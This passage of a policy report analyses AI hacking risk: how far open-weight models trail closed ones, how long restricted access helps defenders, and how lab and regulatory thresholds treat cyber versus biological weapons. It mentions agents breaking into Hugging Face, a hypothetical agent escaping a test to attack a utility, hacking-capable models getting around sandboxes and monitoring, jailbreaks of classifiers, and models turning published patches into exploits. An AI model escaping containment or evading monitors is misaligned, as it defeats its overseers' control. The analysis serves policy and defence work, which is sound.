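The newest measurement, from December 8, is similar. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, a lag of four to five months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind on general benchmarks in early December.

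Irregular's results suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had first seen this kind of progress eight months earlier, in GPT-5.2. In a separate test of finding planted flaws, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed. Closed models also use memorized code, so this does not necessarily distort the comparison, but it makes both kinds of model look better at finding unknown flaws than they are.

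The best current estimate is that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, and the latest results are near the lower end. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. Repeated attempts help a lot with steps the model completes occasionally, though not with steps it can never complete.

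### How long restricted access helps defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders on April 7, 2026. Less than five months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar abilities had "now arrived". Epoch AI's index indicates that GLM-5.3 was still a little weaker than Mythos Preview. If so, the defenders' head start lasted seven months, until Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out in November. The participants in Project Glasswing used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

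A closed competitor caught up much sooner. By the end of April, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in two of ten runs, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. However, OpenAI could still screen requests and ban attackers, so the release of GPT-5.5 did not end the head start as an open-weight release would.

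Most defenders also have less time than the full lag between closed and open-weight models. Suppose an open-weight model follows a closed one by five months, and a hospital's software supplier gets access to the closed model three months late, leaving about nine weeks. If the supplier needs six weeks to find and fix a flaw and the hospital needs four more to install the patch, attackers have the open-weight model about a week before the hospital is patched. The EU's cybersecurity agency was in nearly this position, because it got access to Mythos 5 only about two months before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were public.

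A published fix can help attackers. Developers of open-source software often publish a repair in the code before users receive the update, and an attacker can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Jaeho Lee (2026) showed in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim. The attacker doesn't need a model that is good at discovering flaws, because the defender has already found them. Defenders who use a restricted model to find thousands of bugs therefore have to get the repairs to users quickly, before attackers can exploit the published fixes.

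Each new closed model renews the head start, provided that open-weight models still lag behind and defenders get access to the closed model. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks about 55% to 36% as long as those the leading model can handle (2^(−4/4.7) ≈ 0.55 and 2^(−7/4.7) ≈ 0.36). That advantage is useful to a software company with the newest model, but it does not help an organisation still running software from two years ago.

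### Openness and a limit for hacking

The best example in support of openness is the July break-in at Hugging Face, when the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes its chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Defenders can also run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to a supplier, adapt it to their own systems and count on keeping it. The last point became more persuasive in June, when defenders lost access to Fable 5 overnight.

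Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, considers Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He concludes that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking capabilities, though OpenAI competes with open-weight models.

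Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but that alone does not justify a limit. Hospitals rarely defend themselves with their own AI models. They rely on suppliers and security firms, which can use open-weight models as quickly as attackers can. It matters more whether those firms could get what they need through vetted access. Large firms usually can, but a small firm outside the United States is less likely to be approved and may lose access for political reasons.

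There was some evidence of harm by October, when a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Lambert, a researcher who has long argued for open models, also thinks the strain on security teams may be a sign that the system is working. Disclosures are ambiguous evidence of harm because a reported flaw can be fixed. They also do not show whether the finder used an open-weight model.

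Another objection to a limit is that one developer's restraint achieves little. At least seven Chinese developers release very capable open-weight models, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the national security risks of Chinese AI. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, attackers would have had to wait less than three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, three months is more than half of the current lag, and the delay would have helped defenders who need weeks to install a patch.

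A limit would also have to distinguish between models. If it applied only to models that can write complete exploits for well-protected software on their own, it would probably leave out specialised tools such as Cisco's Antares, a set of open-weight models for finding vulnerabilities in code. It would cover GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight models that defenders most want. A delay would harm those defenders less than a ban would. The developer could offer the model through its own service, with monitoring, and publish the weights once the most important software had been patched. Z.ai did this, but its two-week delay was too short because patches take weeks to months to reach users.

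No government currently requires such a delay for hacking ability. The Chinese frameworks are voluntary, and the White House's framework reportedly leaves out open models. The EU's Code comes closest because it requires safeguards suited to how a model is distributed, but no major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Meta's 2025 framework would have kept a high-risk model private, but a company can drop a limit it adopted voluntarily.

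### The US–China channel for AI incidents

*What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) reports that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American list for AI talks before the September 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The United States proposed that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information that could stop an attack from spreading. China wanted to discuss American controls on advanced chips. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026), but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

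Such a channel would be most useful for an attack that neither government ordered. If an agent escaped from a test at a Chinese company and broke into an American power utility, officials in Washington might take it for a military operation. Chinese officials could use the channel to correct that quickly and explain how to stop the agent. The channel would do much less about espionage like the Chinese campaign of 2025, because a government will not warn the target of its own operation. It would not help much with open-weight models either, since the developer does not know who is running a copy. Both governments would also hesitate to share details of an unpatched vulnerability, because the other side could use the warning to break in.

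## How the rules for hacking differ from the rules for biological weapons

Frameworks that cover hacking nearly always cover biological weapons too, and the biological rules are usually older and more detailed. Some of the rules differ because the attacks require different resources. A hacker may need only a computer, whereas someone making a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Other differences are harder to justify. For example, California's law covers expert AI help for someone making nerve gas but not for someone attacking a power grid.

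### What counts as dangerous help with biology

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background".

The second tier for biological weapons in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the High threshold. In the framework's examples, a first-tier model can already give step-by-step instructions and deal with common failures. A second-tier model answers much as an expert would, with details that a non-specialist would struggle to get from manuals or the open internet, and helps the user troubleshoot successfully. Troubleshooting matters because laboratory work often fails for reasons that written instructions leave out.

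A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for biological threats if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to agents in the top risk class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, such as smallpox. It also qualifies if it can be connected to laboratory equipment and make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI thinks the spread of these abilities could cause millions of deaths because society has few safeguards against such a new disease.

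Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. One covers known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A model reaches this threshold if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them.

The other threshold covers new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the rare specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and specialists who number perhaps a few hundred worldwide.

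Google's threshold covers CBRN weapons in general. A model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase expected harm at severe scale. Google measures this in "reference scenarios", which it does not describe in the framework.

Although most of these documents refer to CBRN weapons, the companies concentrate on biology. OpenAI tests mainly for biological abilities because biological weapons could do more harm than chemical ones. It treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a research subject and sets no threshold for them. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material and specialised equipment. Much of the necessary knowledge is also classified, so a company cannot fully study the risk by itself.

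### The two categories side by side

The table compares the biological and cyber rules in five frameworks. The OpenAI and Anthropic entries cover their voluntary frameworks, not the separate documents they wrote for regulators. The EU entries come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), and the California entries come from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

| Framework | Category | Trigger | Kind of actor | Required safeguards | Security of the weights |
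|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical | High: meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical: help in developing a dangerous new one, or making a threat without people | High: novices. Critical: experts, or the model alone | Misuse safeguards before external release. At Critical, a halt until OpenAI specifies a standard | High standard. No published Critical standard |
| OpenAI | Cyber | High: removing bottlenecks to larger operations. Critical: zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, or novel attacks, without people | High: any. Critical: the model alone | As for biology, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | As for biology |
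| Anthropic | Biological and chemical | Significant help with known weapons, or a substitute for the rare expertise behind new ones | People with basic technical backgrounds, or a well-resourced team | Classifiers, vetted access, red-teaming and bug bounties | ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic | Cyber | No threshold | None | None specific to cyber | None specific to cyber |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN | Additional expected harm at severe scale, with a lower tracked level for significant harm | People with low to medium resources | Acceptable remaining risk before external release, with a safety case at the critical level | Security level 2+ |
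| Google DeepMind | Cyber | Additional expected harm at severe scale from high-impact attacks. No lower level | Any | As for CBRN | Security level 2+ |
| EU Code | CBRN | Any model in the systemic-risk class. The company sets its own risk tiers | Malicious actors of any skill, and people who cause accidents | Whatever makes the risk acceptable | Protection against insiders and well-equipped criminals |
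| EU Code | Cyber | As for CBRN, but only for large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Malicious actors of any skill | As for CBRN | As for CBRN |
| California's SB 53 | CBRN | Expert-level help in making or releasing a weapon, if it could contribute to a catastrophe | Any | A published framework that the company must follow | The company must describe its protections |
| California's SB 53 | Cyber | An attack without meaningful human oversight, if it could contribute to a catastrophe | The model alone | As for CBRN | As for CBRN |

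The EU's Code treats the two categories most alike. Its definitions use nearly the same wording, but the CBRN definition is somewhat wider because it includes accidents and does not require an attack to be large or sophisticated. The difference may matter little in practice, because any systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market.

The rules differ most in California. Suppose one man uses expert-level advice from a model to make a toxic gas and kills 60 people. Another uses advice of the same quality to shut down a hospital group's computers, and 60 patients die. SB 53 covers the risk of the gas attack but not that of the hospital attack, because a person directed the hacking.

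Legislators had some reason to be careful about restricting hacking advice, because security professionals need it every day. But the law applies only to catastrophic harm, so a clause on expert-level help with cyberattacks, with the same harm threshold, would not have affected most ordinary security work.

### Help for novices and automation of attacks

A model can reach OpenAI's High threshold for biology through good advice alone, because that threshold concerns who can carry out an attack. Good advice probably isn't enough to reach the High threshold for cyber, which concerns how much of the work a model can do.

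This difference is reasonable because different things limit the two kinds of attack. Very few people can make a biological weapon, so a model that helped thousands more learn how would greatly increase the danger. Many people can already break into a poorly protected company, but each break-in takes time. Automation removes that limit even if the number of capable hackers stays the same.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that a model might make human hackers vastly more productive before it automated their work, and that the cyber threshold does not clearly require OpenAI to rate such a model High.

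According to the critique, the biological threshold is also vague because OpenAI does not specify how many novices would have to succeed. If a million people have the necessary background, a model that enabled 0.01% of them to make a weapon would create 100 potential attackers, while one that enabled all of them would create a million. Both models could meet the threshold, and even 100 potential attackers would be alarming.

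Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is also harder than testing whether it can hack. A tester can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish, as AISI does, but cannot ethically ask a novice to make a dangerous virus. Testers have to use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or experiments with harmless organisms. A model could do well on these and still leave a novice unable to produce a weapon. Companies therefore have better evidence about cyber abilities than about biological ones, which weakens the argument that cyber abilities are too uncertain to set a threshold for.

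The focus on novices may also miss some dangerous users. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. The phrase "could support" is weak evidence of what the scientists intended. Still, a trained scientist needs less help than a novice to do serious harm, much as an elite hacking group needs less help than an amateur. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* nevertheless assigns the lowest biological tier to a model that only lowers barriers for experts, unless it helps them create a new threat.

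### Where the cyber rules are stricter

OpenAI requires protection against misaligned behaviour when it widely uses a model rated High for cyber capability inside the company. A High biological rating does not clearly trigger the same requirement. OpenAI explains that a model good at hacking might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that contain it, which could undermine the company's ability to manage "all other risks". Knowing how to make a biological virus would not help a model get around these controls.

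The break-in at Hugging Face shows that this concern was justified. It also means that poor control of a model's hacking ability can weaken biological safeguards, because a model that gets out of its test environment may escape the filters around it.

A High biological capability can also lead to a report on misalignment safeguards if the model has long-range autonomy. OpenAI lists this report as a "potential" response, which is much weaker than a requirement, for models that combine long-range autonomy with a High capability of any kind. The report would make sense for a model that could operate a laboratory by itself.

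OpenAI must also contribute to better defensive policies and tools once a model is rated High for cyber capability, while the equivalent duty for pandemic preparedness begins only at Critical. This is a little surprising, since OpenAI thinks society has few safeguards against a new disease. Better disease surveillance and vaccine production take years to build, so it would make sense to begin that work at High.

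### Why Google protects both kinds of model equally

Google recommends security level 2+ for model weights at both its CBRN and cyber capability levels. This level starts from the second of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation, and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google DeepMind's reason for its CBRN rule is that the people who would gain most from a stolen model lack the skill to steal it. The harm could be very great because some CBRN threats are difficult to defend against, but Google DeepMind does not expect people with low to medium resources to match the hacking ability of RAND's third class of attacker, which includes criminal syndicates.

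A model that can help with hacking is likely to attract much more capable thieves than one that can help with biological weapons, because states might want it. But Google thinks "automated cyber-defense and social adaptation" would limit the damage, so it does not consider stricter security worth the harm to innovation.

The argument about CBRN does not cover the case where one group steals the weights and another uses them. A criminal syndicate could steal and publish the model, and a weaker group could then run it without safeguards. Google mentions leaks as a danger but explains the security level mainly in terms of who would use the model.

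The cyber argument depends on defenders adapting quickly enough. It is more convincing if an equally capable open-weight model will appear within four to seven months anyway, because a theft would then give the attacker only a short advantage. But an intelligence agency could do a lot of damage in that time, and could use the stolen model secretly, so defenders might not know they had to adapt.

Anthropic recommends much stronger security for the most dangerous biological models. If a model can substitute for rare experts on new weapons, Anthropic thinks the whole industry should protect its weights roughly to RAND's fourth security level, which is meant to stop most operations by states. Anthropic's own plan promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, a standard below that level.

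In the notes to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic argued that many people were more likely to get help with biological weapons from a model without safeguards through a universal jailbreak than through stolen weights. That argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because a single state with a private copy of the model could attack thousands of targets itself.

Google has a lower "tracked" level for CBRN but not for cyber, which is harder to explain because a lower level would matter more in cyber. Cyberattacks that do significant but not severe harm happen constantly, while CBRN attacks of any size are rare. Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its analysis develops.

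### Biological safeguards came first

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold for CBRN weapons. OpenAI warned of similar abilities in June, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High in biology. OpenAI's cyber rules applied later. In December, the company said it was planning as though every new model could be High in cyber, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It released its first High cyber model in February 2026, seven months after ChatGPT Agent. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026, almost 11 months after it activated ASL-3.

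The companies therefore acted first on biological weapons, although there was less evidence that anyone had misused AI for them. Anthropic disclosed the Chinese espionage campaign in November 2025, but no comparable biological attack was publicly known when the biological safeguards began. This order makes sense if a single biological attack could kill millions, because safeguards introduced after the first attack would come too late. That reasoning does not explain why Anthropic still had no formal cyber threshold a year after the espionage campaign.

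Biological safeguards have also had more attention since then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of matching the company's bug bounty participants at finding jailbreaks, with a focus on the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties that ran against its biological classifiers from April to September 2026, and declared the goal met on October 6. The methods may also work on cyber classifiers, but the comparison did not test this.

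### Vetted access for biologists and security researchers

Strict biological filters, like strict cyber filters, block legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters so that they blocked about 85% fewer requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that the model still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

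Such a large reduction suggests that the first filters were far too broad. But the remaining block still covers whole fields, so it may stop a vaccine researcher from asking a routine question about a virus. Anthropic's cyber filters depend more on what the user wants to do. The line between finding a flaw and exploiting it is easier to draw than a similar line in virology, where an experiment that explains how a virus spreads may also help someone make it spread faster.

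In both fields, users who need fuller access can apply to be vetted. Under ASL-3, Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its biological classifiers, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme unlocks hacking abilities for approved security researchers.

Biologists are probably easier to vet than security researchers. Most work at a university, company or hospital, where a safety committee may already review dangerous experiments. Many good security researchers work alone, and verifying their identity does not reveal what they will do with an exploit. They can offer other evidence, such as a history of reporting flaws responsibly or written permission to test a client's network.

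A malicious biologist who is wrongly approved for access still has to do the laboratory work, which leaves time for someone to notice, whereas a malicious hacker can use an exploit within minutes. Vetted-access programmes for hacking therefore need closer monitoring after approval, while those for biology should be more reluctant to approve the most dangerous requests.

### Whether hacking deserves looser rules

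Defenders benefit more directly from hacking skill than from knowledge of biological weapons. Finding a flaw in a program is much of the work of fixing it, whereas learning to make a virus doesn't teach someone to make a vaccine. The vulnerabilities that defenders found through Project Glasswing are good evidence of this benefit. It is a strong reason to let people use models to find flaws, but a much weaker reason to let them use models to evade security software or steal data.

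Software makers can also patch a flaw, while nobody can quickly make people immune to a new disease. In principle, a patch protects every user of a program at almost no additional cost. But patches reach users slowly, and attackers can study a published patch to find the flaw and exploit it before users update. Patching also protects old industrial control systems much less well than it protects browsers. Factories and water companies may run these systems for decades, sometimes after the supplier has stopped issuing updates, and they cannot always shut down a plant to install a patch.

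Another argument is that cyberattacks are frequent and mostly limited, so developers can learn from small cases before a large one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* applies a version of this argument to both biology and cyber. It predicts that small-scale misuse will happen and be noticed first, at least if the developer can withdraw the model.

For biology, this expectation seems too optimistic. Serious attempts are rare, and the first successful one could cause enormous harm. According to the critique itself, a record of few jailbreaks is poor evidence of safety when a single team's success would be unacceptable. In cyber, early cases are more informative, and developers have used them to improve their monitoring. But a self-spreading attack such as NotPetya can go from a few victims to thousands before anyone can learn from it, and a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight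 model.

The best argument for putting biological risks first is that pandemic deaths are irreversible, while many organisations can repair the damage from a cyberattack by restoring files from backups. But a cyberattack can also kill hospital patients or destroy electrical equipment that takes months to replace, and nobody can make stolen identity records secret again.

Speed favours the attacker in a cyberattack, where an intruder can take over several servers within minutes. A disease takes days or weeks to spread, which may give health authorities time to isolate patients, but the delay also lets the attacker disappear before anyone falls ill. The EU's Code tells companies to consider whether harm could arrive faster than safeguards can respond, whether it is reversible, and how the balance between attack and defence affects the risk.

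These arguments justify different safeguards for hacking, especially more freedom to look for vulnerabilities and larger vetted-access programmes. They do not justify leaving out a threshold, as Anthropic does, or leaving out human hackers, as California does. A model that can take over a hospital network should require a formal release decision, even if the hospital could eventually restore its files.

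### DNA screening and a possible cyber equivalent

Biology has a checkpoint outside the AI model. Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence usually has to order synthetic DNA. Many suppliers compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and toxins and check who the customer is. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, requires its members to do both. A supplier could therefore still refuse an order from a novice who has perfect instructions from a jailbroken model.

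Screening DNA orders has several gaps. Some suppliers do not belong to the consortium, and a customer can divide a suspicious order among several companies. Benchtop machines let laboratories make short pieces of DNA themselves. AI design tools may produce a harmful protein whose sequence resembles none on the list. An attacker who gets a natural sample of a pathogen may not need synthetic DNA.

A cyberattack does not require anyone to order physical materials, because an exploit is only information. The closest equivalent to a supplier may be the hosting company, which could check customers who run large open-weight models and look for attacks leaving its network. But criminals can run smaller models on their own machines or use stolen cloud accounts.

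Payment is another possible checkpoint. A ransomware gang usually wants to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, so exchanges can identify customers and freeze suspicious funds. This can make extortion less profitable but does nothing about spies and saboteurs, who don't need payment from their victims.

Neither checkpoint stops an attack as directly as refusing a DNA order does. For someone using a closed model, the developer's filters may be the last outside control before the target's defences, so they matter more in cyber than in biology. However, a well-protected company can detect and stop an intruder, while a person exposed to a new virus has few defences. The lack of an equally direct checkpoint is therefore most serious for organisations with weak security.

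### Many small attacks or one catastrophe

A simple calculation shows why people disagree about which danger deserves more attention. Expected harm is the number of attackers multiplied by each attacker's chance of success and the damage from a success. The figures in this illustration are invented:

| Danger | Attackers a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
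| Small cyberattacks | 10,000 | 20% | $1 million | $2 billion |
| Biological catastrophe | 5 | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Cyber catastrophe | 5 | 1% | $100 billion | $5 billion |

With these figures, the biological catastrophe has a higher expected harm than all the small cyberattacks together. But if its chance of success were 0.01%, its expected harm would be $0.5 billion, a quarter of that from the small attacks. The expected harms are equal at 0.04%. The comparison therefore depends mainly on a very small probability that nobody can measure well.

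It would take a long time to learn from experience how likely a biological attack is to succeed. With five attempts a year, the chance of a century without a catastrophe would be 61% if each attempt had a 0.1% chance of success and 95% if each had a 0.01% chance, so such a century would be consistent with either estimate. By contrast, insurers and police can count small cyberattacks every year and correct their estimates.

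If a model doubled the chance of a successful biological attack from 0.1% to 0.2%, it would add $5 billion of expected harm. Automation that let each of the 10,000 hackers attack ten times as many targets with the same success rate would add $18 billion. A threshold that excluded attacks with limited individual damage would leave out that increase.

If a self-spreading attack on critical infrastructure had a 1% chance of success and could cause $100 billion in damage, it would deserve as much attention as the biological catastrophe in the table. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.01% would put the expected harm at only $50 million and could reasonably accept looser rules. The disagreement is then about whether defenders would contain such an attack, and tests against active security teams could help answer that question.

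Measuring harm in money also leaves out much of what makes biological weapons frightening. If the biological catastrophe killed ten million people, the original figures would imply an average of 50,000 deaths a year, while most small cyberattacks kill no one. A policymaker who gives extra weight to disasters that society might not recover from has a good reason to put the strictest safeguards against biological weapons. That policymaker should still want a cyber threshold that counts large numbers of ordinary attacks, because they are the harm most certain to occur.
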